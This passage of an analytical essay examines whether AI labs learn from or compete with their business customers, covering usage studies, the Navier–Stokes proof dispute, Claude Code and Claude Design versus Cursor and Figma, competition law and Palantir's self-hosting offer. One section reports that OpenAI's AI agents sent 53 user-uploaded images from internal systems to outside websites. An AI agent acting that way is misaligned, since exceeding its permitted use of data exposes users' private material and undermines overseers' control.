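With the fraud memo, such a system might report that insurers use Claude to check claims against invoices. The lab would learn that there is demand for fraud software, but not which invoices to worry about. How much of the rule it learns depends on how finely the system divides the tasks. A group called "insurance claims" reveals none of the rule, while one called "checking the age of suppliers after warehouse fires" reveals much of it. If only one insurer works that way, a minimum group size should keep the description from the analysts, provided the system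 counts organisations and not messages, since one insurer can easily send thousands of messages about the same rule.

Matching messages with financial results could also show which uses of AI go together with rising profits. OpenAI's sample averages about 9,600 messages per organisation, which is enough to compare industries but probably not to explain why one insurer outperforms another. Such correlations would mostly help a lab decide what to build next.

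Chavez writes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated versions of customers' data to improve its products and add features. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's main agreement, which bans using customer content to improve its services, though Chavez may have meant another document or version. Since the studies exist, OpenAI evidently believes it may compile such statistics. This is the only route for which the labs have published proof that they learn from business customers.

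### Engineers in the customer's office

To build a fraud system for the insurer, engineers from a lab or its deployment company have to understand how the insurer's investigators work. They would read the memo, sit in on meetings and hear which signs the investigators no longer trust, and much of this never appears in a prompt.

The confidentiality clauses forbid the engineers to copy the memo for the next client, but can hardly make them forget what they have learned. Six months later, the same team might build a system for a rival and include a field for the age of each supplier, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. The rival would still have to find out that one year is the right limit, but it would know what to test.

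Engineers who work closely with one customer could carry its methods to another. Every consulting firm has this problem, and so does Palantir, whose engineers have worked this way for longer than the labs' have. A customer can ask that the team not work for its competitors for a year or two, as consulting clients sometimes do. There seems to be no public case of a lab's engineers passing on a customer's methods, though an outsider would struggle to notice if they did.

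### Know-how bought elsewhere

A lab that wants to know how insurers detect fraud can hire someone who used to do it. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. At that rate, 200 hours with a retired fraud investigator would cost $30,000. The investigator could write realistic claims, mark the model's answers and explain the mistakes. This work would be better teaching material than most of what a lab would find in its logs.

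WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had also asked contractors to remove confidential information from real work they had done in past and current jobs, then upload it. The contractors had to decide what was confidential. A former employee of the insurer might delete the customers' names from a claims file but leave in the reason for the referral, which the insurer would most want to protect.

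Labs also train agents in simulated workplaces, with imitation email accounts, databases and business software. A simulated insurer might have 500 invented claims, 10 of them fraudulent, and the training would reward the agent for finding those 10. If a former investigator built the 60-day pattern into the fraudulent claims, the agent could learn it from data that never belonged to a customer.

None of this breaches the lab's contract with the insurer, which covers only what the insurer sends. The investigator may be breaking a promise to a former employer, but the insurer can't act on that until it finds out. Its rule could leak this way even if it never bought a token, and running its own models on its own computers wouldn't help. Labs can also get much of the same knowledge legally, and in a more useful form, by paying experts, which weakens the case that they need to take their customers'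 data.

### The leaked ChatGPT images

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had sent material from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The agents had posted 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training (Mills 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links to the images were unlisted. Mills called this incident the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

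OpenAI removes account details from such data before training, then filters out names, contact details and account numbers, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with its practices told Reuters that personal details can still remain. OpenAI conceded that posting the user images was "not an appropriate use of this data".

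OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, so this isn't evidence that it took anything from commercial customers. But it shows that training data can leak without passing through a model's weights. If an employee of the insurer had uploaded a photo of a page of the memo to a personal account, the photo could have been in the same systems.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The best-known allegation that a lab benefited from a user's work concerns mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there was a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on related questions for most of a year in a private collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. They had a breakthrough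 on 15 August 2026, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes, reaching a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI published it on 8 September. Buckmaster wrote that he had asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions and had received no answer, but said he was not accusing anyone.

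OpenAI's position changed within days. Its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next evening OpenAI told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts. Chavez quotes a 10 September statement in which OpenAI said an internal review had confirmed that the prompts had no influence, apparently without the two-month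 limit.

The mathematical evidence is mixed. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution used a method similar to the pair's, and Buckmaster thought hardly anyone else was trying that approach. But OpenAI says it gave all four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, so some of them would have tried this one without a tip. Its agents also used a quite different method to solve a version of a related problem, on the Euler equations, that the pair had not solved. OpenAI's denial is plausible, but no outsider can check it. It is also unclear whether Buckmaster used a personal or business account, which determines whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts.

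By OpenAI's account, the rumour mattered more than any prompt, and no contract between a lab and its customers covers rumours. Willison estimated that the tokens would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a lab values such a proof at $50 million. If it thinks its agents have a 5 per cent chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of $2.5 million, which is too little to justify the cost. If a rumour that someone has succeeded raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected value rises to $30 million, twice the cost.

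The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton were among the large firms demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of some models. The Information listed the Navier–Stokes equation among the report's topics, which suggests that the dispute involving it was one of the firms' reasons.

### Tom Chavez's argument

Chavez built his argument about know-how partly on this episode, writing of Navier–Stokes that "knowing where someone is digging is worth almost as much as the gold." He thinks the labs have used up most of the public internet and now need to learn how companies think. He runs a venture studio and co-founded Ketch, which sells privacy and consent software, so he gains if companies worry about what they share.

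He compares this to Google's dealings with newspapers. In 2004 he warned publishers against letting Google sell their advertising space cheaply. By his account, Google learned who read what and what advertisers would pay, and advertisers could soon reach the same readers elsewhere for much less. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022. The comparison is useful because Google didn't need to copy articles to weaken the papers. But newspapers also lost their classified advertisements to free websites and many of their readers to social media, so Google's knowledge explains only part of the fall.

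Chavez is right that a promise about training covers only the models. OpenAI said that its models "don't learn from your usage", and he answers, "The models don't. The company does." The usage studies support that narrow point, but not the claim in his headline that the labs are "stealing how you think". A table of tasks and job titles shows where companies use AI, but the insurer's edge lies in a detail much more specific than that.

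The mathematical example also makes his case look stronger than it is. A proof needs no private data, and a computer can check it, so a lab that learns where to look can work out the proof itself. A lab that learns that an insurer cut its fraud losses by looking at suppliers can't work out the rest of the method that way. To find the 60 days and the one-year limit, it would need thousands of past claims and the investigators' findings on each, and those records belong to insurers. Chavez's warning is stronger for know-how that anyone could rediscover once they knew it existed, such as a better algorithm or a cheaper way to arrange a warehouse.

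## Whether the labs use their position to enter customers' markets

A lab can compete with its customers without reading their prompts. It can see from its invoices which customers are growing, and its standard contracts don't bar it from their markets. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products that compete with some of their customers' products, so for some software firms the answer to Karp's question "Are you going to enter our business?" is already yes. It is less clear how the labs chose those markets and whether customers' data helped them.

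### David Sacks's list

The best-known version of this complaint came from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. In the days after Karp's interview, he posted that Anthropic had launched Claude Science, Claude Security, Claude Legal and Claude Code, each in a category where companies building on its models were already selling products. He described the pattern as "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly," as quoted in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*. He thought Anthropic wanted to dominate the market for models and use that position to take the most profitable industries.

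Tim Higgins, who wrote that column, called Sacks a longtime critic of Anthropic. In October 2025, while still in the White House, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in software start-ups, which stand to lose from Anthropic's expansion. He also worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel, who later co-founded Palantir. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) had made much the same point about Anthropic's industry-specific tools in June.

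Sacks's list is mostly accurate. The product menu on Anthropic's *Claude Design* page has Claude Security and Claude Science under "Specialized", but not Claude Legal. Sacks probably meant the legal plug-in, one of several Anthropic released in early 2026 for different kinds of office work. His description fits coding better than security, where companies such as CrowdStrike had built large businesses years before Claude existed.

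The list is weak evidence about how Anthropic picks its markets, because all four are large and well known. Anthropic could have chosen them by studying its customers' traffic or by reading the business press. Sacks named no case in which Anthropic released an obscure product soon after a customer had quietly started making money from the same idea, which would be more suspicious. For example, the insurer would have good reason to ask questions if it had turned its warehouse guide into profitable software that nobody outside the company knew about, and Anthropic then launched a tool for pricing warehouse fire risk.

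### Coding tools and Claude Code

The start-up behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, buys models from Anthropic and other labs and became one of Anthropic's important customers. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which does much of the same work as Cursor. By June 2026 Claude Code had overtaken both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI also competes with many of its own customers through its coding tool, Codex.

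Anthropic could see the demand for AI coding tools without inside information. GitHub had been selling Copilot since 2022, Cursor was widely known to be popular, and Anthropic's own engineers write code. Anthropic says Claude Code began as an internal tool. Customers had some warning that Anthropic might compete with them if they read an interview that Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, gave soon after Claude Code's release. He said the company would keep selling its models through the API but would also build more specialised agents that suited the models' strengths.

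As a supplier, Anthropic could still see things that outsiders couldn't. Cursor's bills would have shown how fast its use was growing, probably weeks or months before any public figure did. Its requests would have shown which programming tasks users brought to the tool and where Claude kept failing. Cursor itself has the best record of which suggestions users accept, but a lab could infer much of this from the next request, which often contains the edited code. The contracts bar a lab from using that code to design a rival product, but it is less clear that they bar it from using the bills.

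Nobody seems to have shown that Anthropic used Cursor's content to build Claude Code. Its more certain advantage is that it gets tokens at cost. Suppose the tokens a programmer uses in a month cost Anthropic $40 to produce, and a start-up pays $80 for them. If each company spends another $10 per programmer on support and other costs, Anthropic spends $50 in total and the start-up spends $90.

| Monthly price to the programmer | Start-up's profit | Anthropic's profit if it sells directly | Anthropic's profit if it supplies the start-up |
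|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $50 | $40 |
| $90 | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| $70 | −$20 | $20 | $40 |

These figures are invented, and Anthropic's real costs are secret, but the example shows why an independent tool is in a difficult position. At $90 a month, Anthropic earns as much from its own product as it would from supplying the start-up, while the start-up earns nothing. If Anthropic gives up some profit to win customers, it can set a price at which the start-up loses money on every programmer. The start-up can avoid this by using another company's cheaper models or by making a better product that people will pay more for.

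Cursor was still doing well in November 2025, nine months after Claude Code appeared. It announced a funding round that valued it at $29.3 billion and said its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Those are its latest detailed public figures that are easy to compare with this period. Claude Code's success may have slowed Cursor's growth, but the market was expanding fast enough for both products to grow.

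Anthropic has also limited what customers can do with its models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model quietly gave worse results to customers who were using it to build their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and began telling customers when the restriction applied. It said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from using its models to improve their own. The Decoder reports that developers suspected Anthropic of saving the best technology for its own products. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist on Cursor's board, was among those worried about access, and had predicted in April that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually get to use them.

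To apply such a restriction, Anthropic's software presumably has to classify prompts by what the customer is working on. This sorting is the nearest thing to evidence that a lab has used customer content against possible competitors, but no one has shown that anything learned from the prompts went into a product.

### Figma and Claude Design

Figma makes software for designing websites and apps. It was Anthropic's partner and used Claude to power its AI tool, Figma Make. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which produces designs from a written description.

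Figma's complaint is mainly about how Anthropic behaved before the launch. The Decoder reports that Anthropic asked Figma and Canva, another design company, to be launch partners a few weeks beforehand. Shortly before the release, Anthropic added so many features that the product competed directly with theirs, and Figma withdrew.

Krieger was also on Figma's board. He co-led the Anthropic team that built Claude Design, according to Konrad (2026), in *A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud*. He resigned from the board on 14 April, three days before the launch. *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board* noted that Figma disclosed his departure on the day The Information reported that Anthropic was planning design tools. Figma wrote in its filing that he had not left over any "disagreement", according to Anochie (2026), in *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic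 Targets the Canvas*.

At a private event on 20 April, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, praised Krieger but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." OpenAI's board had used almost the same words when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Konrad reported that Anthropic had not expected a quarrel.

Plenty of public evidence showed that people wanted to design with Claude. In February, the trading firm Jane Street had published a post on its blog titled *I design with Claude more than Figma now*. Google already had a design tool called Stitch, and Adobe was adding AI to its own products.

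For *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, the software engineer Valiukas inspected the traffic between Claude Design and his browser. He found 30,240 characters of instructions, 55 tools and a second agent that checked the work, but "no secret model". He thought a user could get most of the same results from Claude Code with good enough instructions. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic built the product without Figma's secrets. It doesn't rule out that customer data improved the underlying model, because browser traffic doesn't reveal what a model was trained on.

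Anthropic had two private sources of information about Figma. As Figma Make's supplier, it processed users' requests for designs and their complaints about the results. Those requests would be useful to anyone building a competing tool, but Anthropic's standard terms forbid using them for that. Krieger's seat on Figma's board may have been a more useful source. Directors normally see a company's plans, sales figures and worries about competitors, none of which would pass through an API. A director's legal duties protect that information, which a zero data retention agreement would not have covered.

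There are no reports that Field accused Anthropic of using Figma's data, and no public evidence that Krieger passed anything on. The known facts support a complaint about candour between partners rather than a charge of theft. That complaint is still serious for a company deciding how much to tell its supplier.

Anthropic says Claude Design attracted more than a million users in its first week (Tarre 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*). Its effect on Figma is less clear. Figma's shares fell 6.8 per cent on launch day, but they had already dropped from a peak of $143 to about $21 by early 2026, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. At $21, a 6.8 per cent fall is $1.43 a share, compared with the earlier drop of about $122. Figma still has to decide how far to work with the labs. Salesforce seems comfortable with customers reaching its software through a chatbot such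 as Claude, while Figma wants people to keep coming to its own app, according to The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets*.

The episode hurt Anthropic's reputation with other customers. *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times in late July, reported growing distrust among start-up founders over the company's competitive tactics. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI at the software company Notion, thought some firms might have trusted Anthropic too much, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian account of the Journal's report, *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic*. Some founders began looking at open-weight models after the launch.

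Some customers also feared that Anthropic would use the data it retained from Fable 5 to develop competing products. A spokesperson answered that employees could not view the stored conversations and that Anthropic did not train new models on them. The first claim was overstated, because Anthropic's documents allow approved reviewers to read flagged conversations. The answer also left open whether Anthropic consults its usage statistics when it decides what to build.

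### The labs' deployment companies

OpenAI's Deployment Company competes most directly with consultancies and with Palantir, which is an OpenAI customer. Karp dismissed the company as a farce in June. Palantir's way of working was already public, so OpenAI did not need to spy on Palantir to get the idea. Business Insider noted that Google was also adopting the same approach.

OpenAI could in principle learn more from Palantir's traffic. When Palantir's AIP calls a model, it has to send instructions and some of the customer's data, and a large enough sample of these requests would show how Palantir breaks a business problem into steps. The customer content rules cover those requests. Neither Karp nor his colleagues have offered evidence that OpenAI studied them, and OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions about Karp's remarks. Palantir's American commercial revenue grew fast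 during 2026, and there is no sign that it lost business to the new company.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction. The Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic was setting up a European AI consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*).

These businesses could eventually make Karp's question more pressing for companies outside the software industry, because engineers who spend a year improving an insurer's claims department learn how to run one. So far the labs have used that kind of work to sell services to insurers and banks. Neither lab seems to have opened an insurance company or bank of its own, and the capital and licences required would be a considerable obstacle.

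### The fall in software shares

Investors started to worry about competition from the labs well before Karp's interview. Shares in software companies fell sharply in early February 2026. The press called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's term for programs that customers rent online. Forbes put the loss at $300 billion in a headline of 4 February.

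More share prices fell later that month, according to the venture capital firm Mayfield. Cybersecurity shares dropped after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. IBM's shares fell 13 per cent in a day after Anthropic said its tools could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Shares in food delivery and payments companies fell after a Substack essay described a hypothetical future in which AI changed the economics of office work.

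A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future, so it can fall a long way before a company loses a single customer. In a standard simplified formula,

P = E / (r − g)

E is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the return investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect the payout to grow. With r at 10 per cent and g at 6 per cent, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5 per cent, its value falls by a fifth, to 20 times the payout, although the business has not yet changed.

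The sell-off is therefore good evidence that investors feared competition from AI, but not that Anthropic had misused anyone's data. IBM's shares fell because of what Anthropic said its model could do with COBOL, and the essay on Substack contained no news about any company. The threat can also come from a software company's own customers. In July, shares in Microsoft and IBM wobbled after a report that Starbucks was using AI to replace software it bought from them.

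### John Battelle's comparison with earlier platforms

The writer and media entrepreneur Battelle (2026), in *Who Stole My Alpha?*, thinks the labs are doing what technology companies have done for 25 years. He says Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix grew by "stealing the alpha" of whole sectors, including media, advertising and retail. He connects this to the analyst Ben Thompson's aggregation theory, which holds that a platform that controls the relationship with customers can dictate terms to its suppliers and keep much of the profit.

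Battelle argues that those losing their data can now fight back. Consumers gave up their data in return for convenient services, but corporations are terrified of exposing their strategies and weaknesses. He says Karp and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who made a similar argument in June, are exploiting that fear to sell their own products.

The comparison is useful because it shows that the labs didn't invent this behaviour. But Battelle assumes that AI models have "unfettered access" to companies' core data, which the contracts contradict. He also treats the software sell-off as the first large-scale sign that the labs would use such data to take customers. And powerful companies have been on the losing side before. Netscape, whose web browser Microsoft set out to crush in the 1990s, complained loudly, and the US government sued Microsoft in 1998. The newspapers and retailers that lost out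 to Google and Amazon weren't helpless consumers either. It does seem new that so many large companies in unrelated industries depend on the same few suppliers, which makes it easier for them to demand better terms together. The American banks that helped Anthropic design its safeguards for stored data have already done so.

### What competition law or a contract could forbid

Competition law generally allows a supplier to compete with its customers. Supermarkets sell their own brands beside those of their suppliers, and customers often benefit from the lower prices. The Decoder compares the labs with Microsoft and Google, which courts found to be illegal monopolists after they favoured their own products. But under American law, a company suing a lab for monopolisation must show that the lab has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. That would be difficult while customers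 can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a growing number of open-weight models. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and buys from Anthropic, limited his warning to a single winner in the model race, which he said could "push around and stomp their customers".

The pricing problem in the coding example has a name, a margin squeeze. It arises when

retail price − wholesale price < the rival's other costs

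If the subscription sells for $70 and the tokens cost $80, the difference is −$10, which cannot cover the start-up's other costs of $10. European courts can treat this squeeze as an abuse if the supplier is dominant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that such a squeeze is not illegal in itself when the supplier has no duty to deal with its rival.

In 2022 Amazon settled an EU investigation by promising not to use non-public data about independent sellers in its own retail business. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a similar ban on companies designated as "gatekeepers", but only for listed services such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing. A language model sold through an API isn't clearly a listed service. If such a rule did apply to a lab, it could cover billing and usage figures as well as prompts, which would make it broader than the ban on training.

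A different American law, section 8 of the Clayton Act, restricts people from serving as directors or officers of two competing corporations at once. It may be the simplest explanation for Krieger's resignation from Figma's board, because he had a strong legal reason to leave once Anthropic was about to compete with Figma, whether or not anyone had quarrelled.

Contracts can restrict labs more than the law does. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask a lab to keep the customer's billing and usage records out of product planning, to separate the staff who serve it from those who build competing products, and to give notice before launching one. It also has reason to check Anthropic's clause against competing products, since a literal reading could have put Figma Make in breach on the day Claude Design launched. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has read the clause that way, and Figma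 may well have negotiated different terms. A small start-up probably can't negotiate its terms, and would do better to design its software so that it can switch models quickly.

Large customers can also buy less. In October The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Microsoft sells a competing coding tool, so it had reason to do this regardless of what it thought of Anthropic's conduct.

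## What Palantir offers instead, and what it gains from the accusation

Karp advises companies that distrust the labs to keep their data in their own systems and run an open-weight model on computers they control, with Palantir's software in between. This solves part of the problem, because a lab can't learn from prompts it never receives. But it is expensive and makes the customer dependent on Palantir.

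### How the ontology works

Palantir describes its ontology as a combination of data, logic and action. For the insurer with the private fraud rule, the data would be its claims, policies, warehouses and suppliers, linked so that the software can trace a claim to the building that burned and the firm that sold the stock. The logic would include the fraud rule, and the actions would include paying a claim or referring it to investigators, each with a list of the staff allowed to do it.

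Suppose a claims handler asks whether a new claim looks suspicious.

1. The software checks which records the handler is allowed to see.
2. It collects the ones that bear on this claim, such as the history of the cover and the supplier's date of registration.
3. It runs the fraud rule as ordinary code. The owner raised the cover 41 days before the fire and bought most of the stock from a supplier seven months old, so the claim meets both conditions.
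4. It puts the records and the result into a prompt and asks a language model for a summary and a recommendation.
5. The model recommends a referral. The software confirms that the handler may make one, asks for approval and logs the decision.

The model does only the fourth step and part of the fifth. BTW Media points out that a company can improve its model's reasoning without solving the customer's "internal authority problem". For example, better reasoning alone would not reveal who at the insurer may approve a $2 million payment.

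Karp said on CNBC that the ontology stops a model from caching a customer's data, but that depends on what goes into the prompt and where the model runs. If the fourth step calls Claude or GPT through an API, the lab or its cloud partner receives the prompt, the usual storage rules apply, and the ontology can't make the recipient delete anything.

It can reduce what the recipient gets. Because the fraud rule runs as code, the insurer could send the model only the result and ask it to draft a note to the investigators. The lab would then learn that the insurer had referred a claim, but not that 60 days was the limit. This precaution is useful, but any competent software team could take it without Palantir. It also doesn't work for everything. An underwriter's judgement about an unusual warehouse is hard to turn into code, so the model would have to read the pricing guide itself.

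### Nemotron on the customer's own machines

The insurer would need a model that runs on its own computers for material like the pricing guide. Palantir's offer uses Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can run customised versions on their own machines, train them on their own data and keep full ownership of the resulting weights. The machines can be air-gapped (cut off from unsecured networks).

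Owning the weights is a real improvement on what the labs offer. With Nemotron, the insurer has both θ and Δ and can take them wherever it likes. It can also keep training the model as investigators confirm or correct its recommendations, a process NVIDIA calls a "data flywheel", and no outsider sees the corrections.

This arrangement prevents a lab from learning the fraud rule through training on prompts, fine-tuning or usage statistics. It doesn't prevent a retired investigator from selling the same expertise to a lab. Visiting engineers could also still learn the rule, though they now come from Palantir.

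### The order of the announcements

Palantir and Nvidia built the product in stages. NVIDIA (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that Palantir was building Nemotron models and Nvidia's computing tools into the ontology, and that the home-improvement retailer Lowe's was using the combination for its supply chain. The two companies then published the Sovereign AI Operating System, a reference architecture, or blueprint of hardware and software that work together. On 29 June 2026 they extended it to run Nemotron in air-gapped installations.

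Palantir posted its nine points on AI sovereignty the next day, and Karp appeared on CNBC the day after that. SmarterX says the post followed the interview, but Artefact, a consultancy, dates it to the day before. The order matters a little because posting first makes the interview look more like part of a product launch already under way than an outburst.

The June launch was mainly for US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, although NVIDIA's post mentions commercial businesses too. Karp's complaints on CNBC were mostly about ordinary companies, which have less need for an air gap and less money to spend on one.

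### Whether an open model can match the frontier

The remedy is much more attractive if the customer doesn't have to accept a worse model. NVIDIA says that "with domain-optimized harnesses, strong open models can deliver frontier capabilities", but gives no test results. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with tools, checks its output and prompts it to try again. Palantir's ontology is partly a harness.

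A harness can help a great deal. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An open model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and a closed frontier model 99 per cent. The harness catches four errors in five and gives the model one more attempt, so an error rate of e per step becomes

e × (0.2 + 0.8e)

The chances of finishing the whole task are then:

| | Without the harness | With the harness |
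|---|---|---|
| Open model | 54% | 87% |
| Closed frontier model | 82% | 96% |

The open model with a harness beats the closed model without one, so a seller could truthfully claim frontier-level performance. But a Palantir customer can put the same harness around either model, and with these invented figures the closed model still fails less than a third as often as the open one.

A Nemotron variant fine-tuned on the insurer's ten thousand past decisions could well beat a general closed model that has never seen them, at least on routine claims. The gain should be largest for narrow, repetitive work with many past examples, and smallest for new tasks, such as writing a large program or investigating an unfamiliar kind of fraud. The insurer could narrow the gap by including a few dozen past decisions in the closed model's prompt, but it would then be sending the lab the data it wanted to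 protect.

In general comparisons, the best open models rank close behind the closed ones. Artefact wrote in July that they "come within a whisker of the frontier at a fraction of the cost". It also put China about nine points behind in the frontier race, but didn't name the measure. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then. Most of the open models with the strongest reputations, such as Kimi and GLM, are Chinese. A US defence agency is unlikely to want those, so it has a narrower choice than the general comparisons suggest.

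So NVIDIA's claim is plausible for some jobs but unproven in general. Palantir still offers its customers the labs' models, which suggests that it doesn't consider Nemotron good enough for everything. Artefact recommends renting frontier models for general work and self-hosting models for sensitive tasks. For most companies, that seems more sensible than moving everything to self-hosted models.

### What the remedy costs

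A company that runs its own model no longer pays by the token, but it has to buy and maintain the machines. Suppose a suitable server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, and power and upkeep add $60,000 a year:

$400,000 / 4 + $60,000 = $160,000 a year

The company whose staff make 50,000 requests a day might use 1,000 tokens per request. Over 250 working days, that comes to 12.5 billion tokens, or $125,000 at $10 per million, so owning the server would cost slightly more than renting the model. If agents multiplied the traffic by ten, the token bill would rise to $1.25 million. Owning would then be much cheaper, even if the company needed three servers at a total cost of $480,000.

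The non-profit health system that signed with Palantir for $37 million over three years is paying about $12.3 million a year, nearly a hundred times the $125,000 token bill. That money also buys software and engineers that the health system presumably wanted anyway, so it would be unfair to count all of it as the price of privacy. But a company that only wants to keep its prompts away from a lab can download an open-weight model and run it without Palantir.

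*Open Model, Closed Environment*, a review by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, gave the product full marks on finances because it replaces an open-ended token bill with a predictable computing cost. That assessment left out Palantir's fee.

### The nine points

Palantir's post on X mixes sound advice with sales material. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes several of the post's nine points, and Artefact paraphrases all of them.

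| Point | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. Control of your AI decides your institution's future | Anyone, but it is too general to act on |
| 2. Keep your data, because giving it away costs you today's edge and tomorrow's | Any customer |
| 3. Tokenmaxxing rewards throwaway scripts over lasting software | Any customer, and every rival of the labs |
| 4. Control the weights that hold your institution's memory | Customers that fine-tune models, and sellers of open-weight systems |
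| 5. The right architecture lets you keep control and build on your know-how | Mostly Palantir, which sells such an architecture |
| 6. Don't turn technical sovereignty into politics | Mostly Palantir |
| 7. Choose technology for expertise, not politics | Any customer, but Palantir especially |
| 8. Learn from institutions that deliver under pressure | Mostly Palantir, with its military customers |
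| 9. Trust track records | Established suppliers, including Palantir |

Palantir's second point, "data retention is your treasure", is oddly phrased. It means that customers should keep their own data, whereas the labs use "retention" to mean storing their customers' data.

The third point includes the post's most direct attack on the labs: "There is a reason why those selling tokens refuse to charge based on value." Karp made the same argument on CNBC, and it is weak. The advice not to judge staff by their token use is still good.

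The sixth and seventh points are easier to understand given Palantir's troubles in Europe. The Next Web reports that France's foreign intelligence service dropped Palantir for a French rival and that Germany's military has avoided the company. Those governments say sovereignty means not depending on a single American supplier. In a single post, Palantir calls for sovereignty when the supplier is OpenAI or Anthropic and warns against politicising sovereignty.

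Palantir followed the post in July with a white paper, *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*.

### What Palantir earns

Palantir's shares rose 8 or 9 per cent around the time of the launch and the interview. It is unclear how much Karp's accusation contributed. theCUBE Research and SiliconANGLE link a rise of about 9 per cent to the Nvidia product, while Artefact reports 8 per cent for "that day" without making clear which day.

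CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In* describes sovereign AI as a key theme of Palantir's August earnings call. The company reported second-quarter revenue of $1.9 billion, up 93 per cent on the year before. Karp's accusation can't have contributed to that revenue, because the quarter ended on 30 June, the day before the interview.

The third quarter is the first that could show an effect of the accusation. Revenue rose 96 per cent to $2.3 billion, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). American commercial revenue, which includes the companies Karp was addressing, grew by 148 per cent, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That was about the same as the 149 per cent growth in the second quarter, before the accusation.

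Any gain from the accusation might show up in new contracts sooner than in revenue, which partly comes from deals signed earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) reports that total contract value rose by only 6 per cent, to $2.92 billion. This gives some reason to doubt that frightened companies were rushing to sign, but it doesn't prove that demand is slowing, because the figure includes government contracts and one or two very large deals can distort it.

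Karp's stronger motive may be the share price. Investors valued Palantir at $412.5 billion in early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026), and the company expected about $8.53 billion of revenue for the year. The ratio is

412.5 / 8.53 ≈ 48

Palantir is worth 48 times its annual revenue, so it has to persuade investors that it will grow for many years. The greatest threat to their confidence is the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic could do Palantir's job, which CNBC had asked Karp about in June. That threat shrinks if customers come to see the labs as thieves. Karp doesn't hide the connection, saying in November, "The Sovereign AI moment is purpose-built for Palantir."

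### Palantir's ties to the labs

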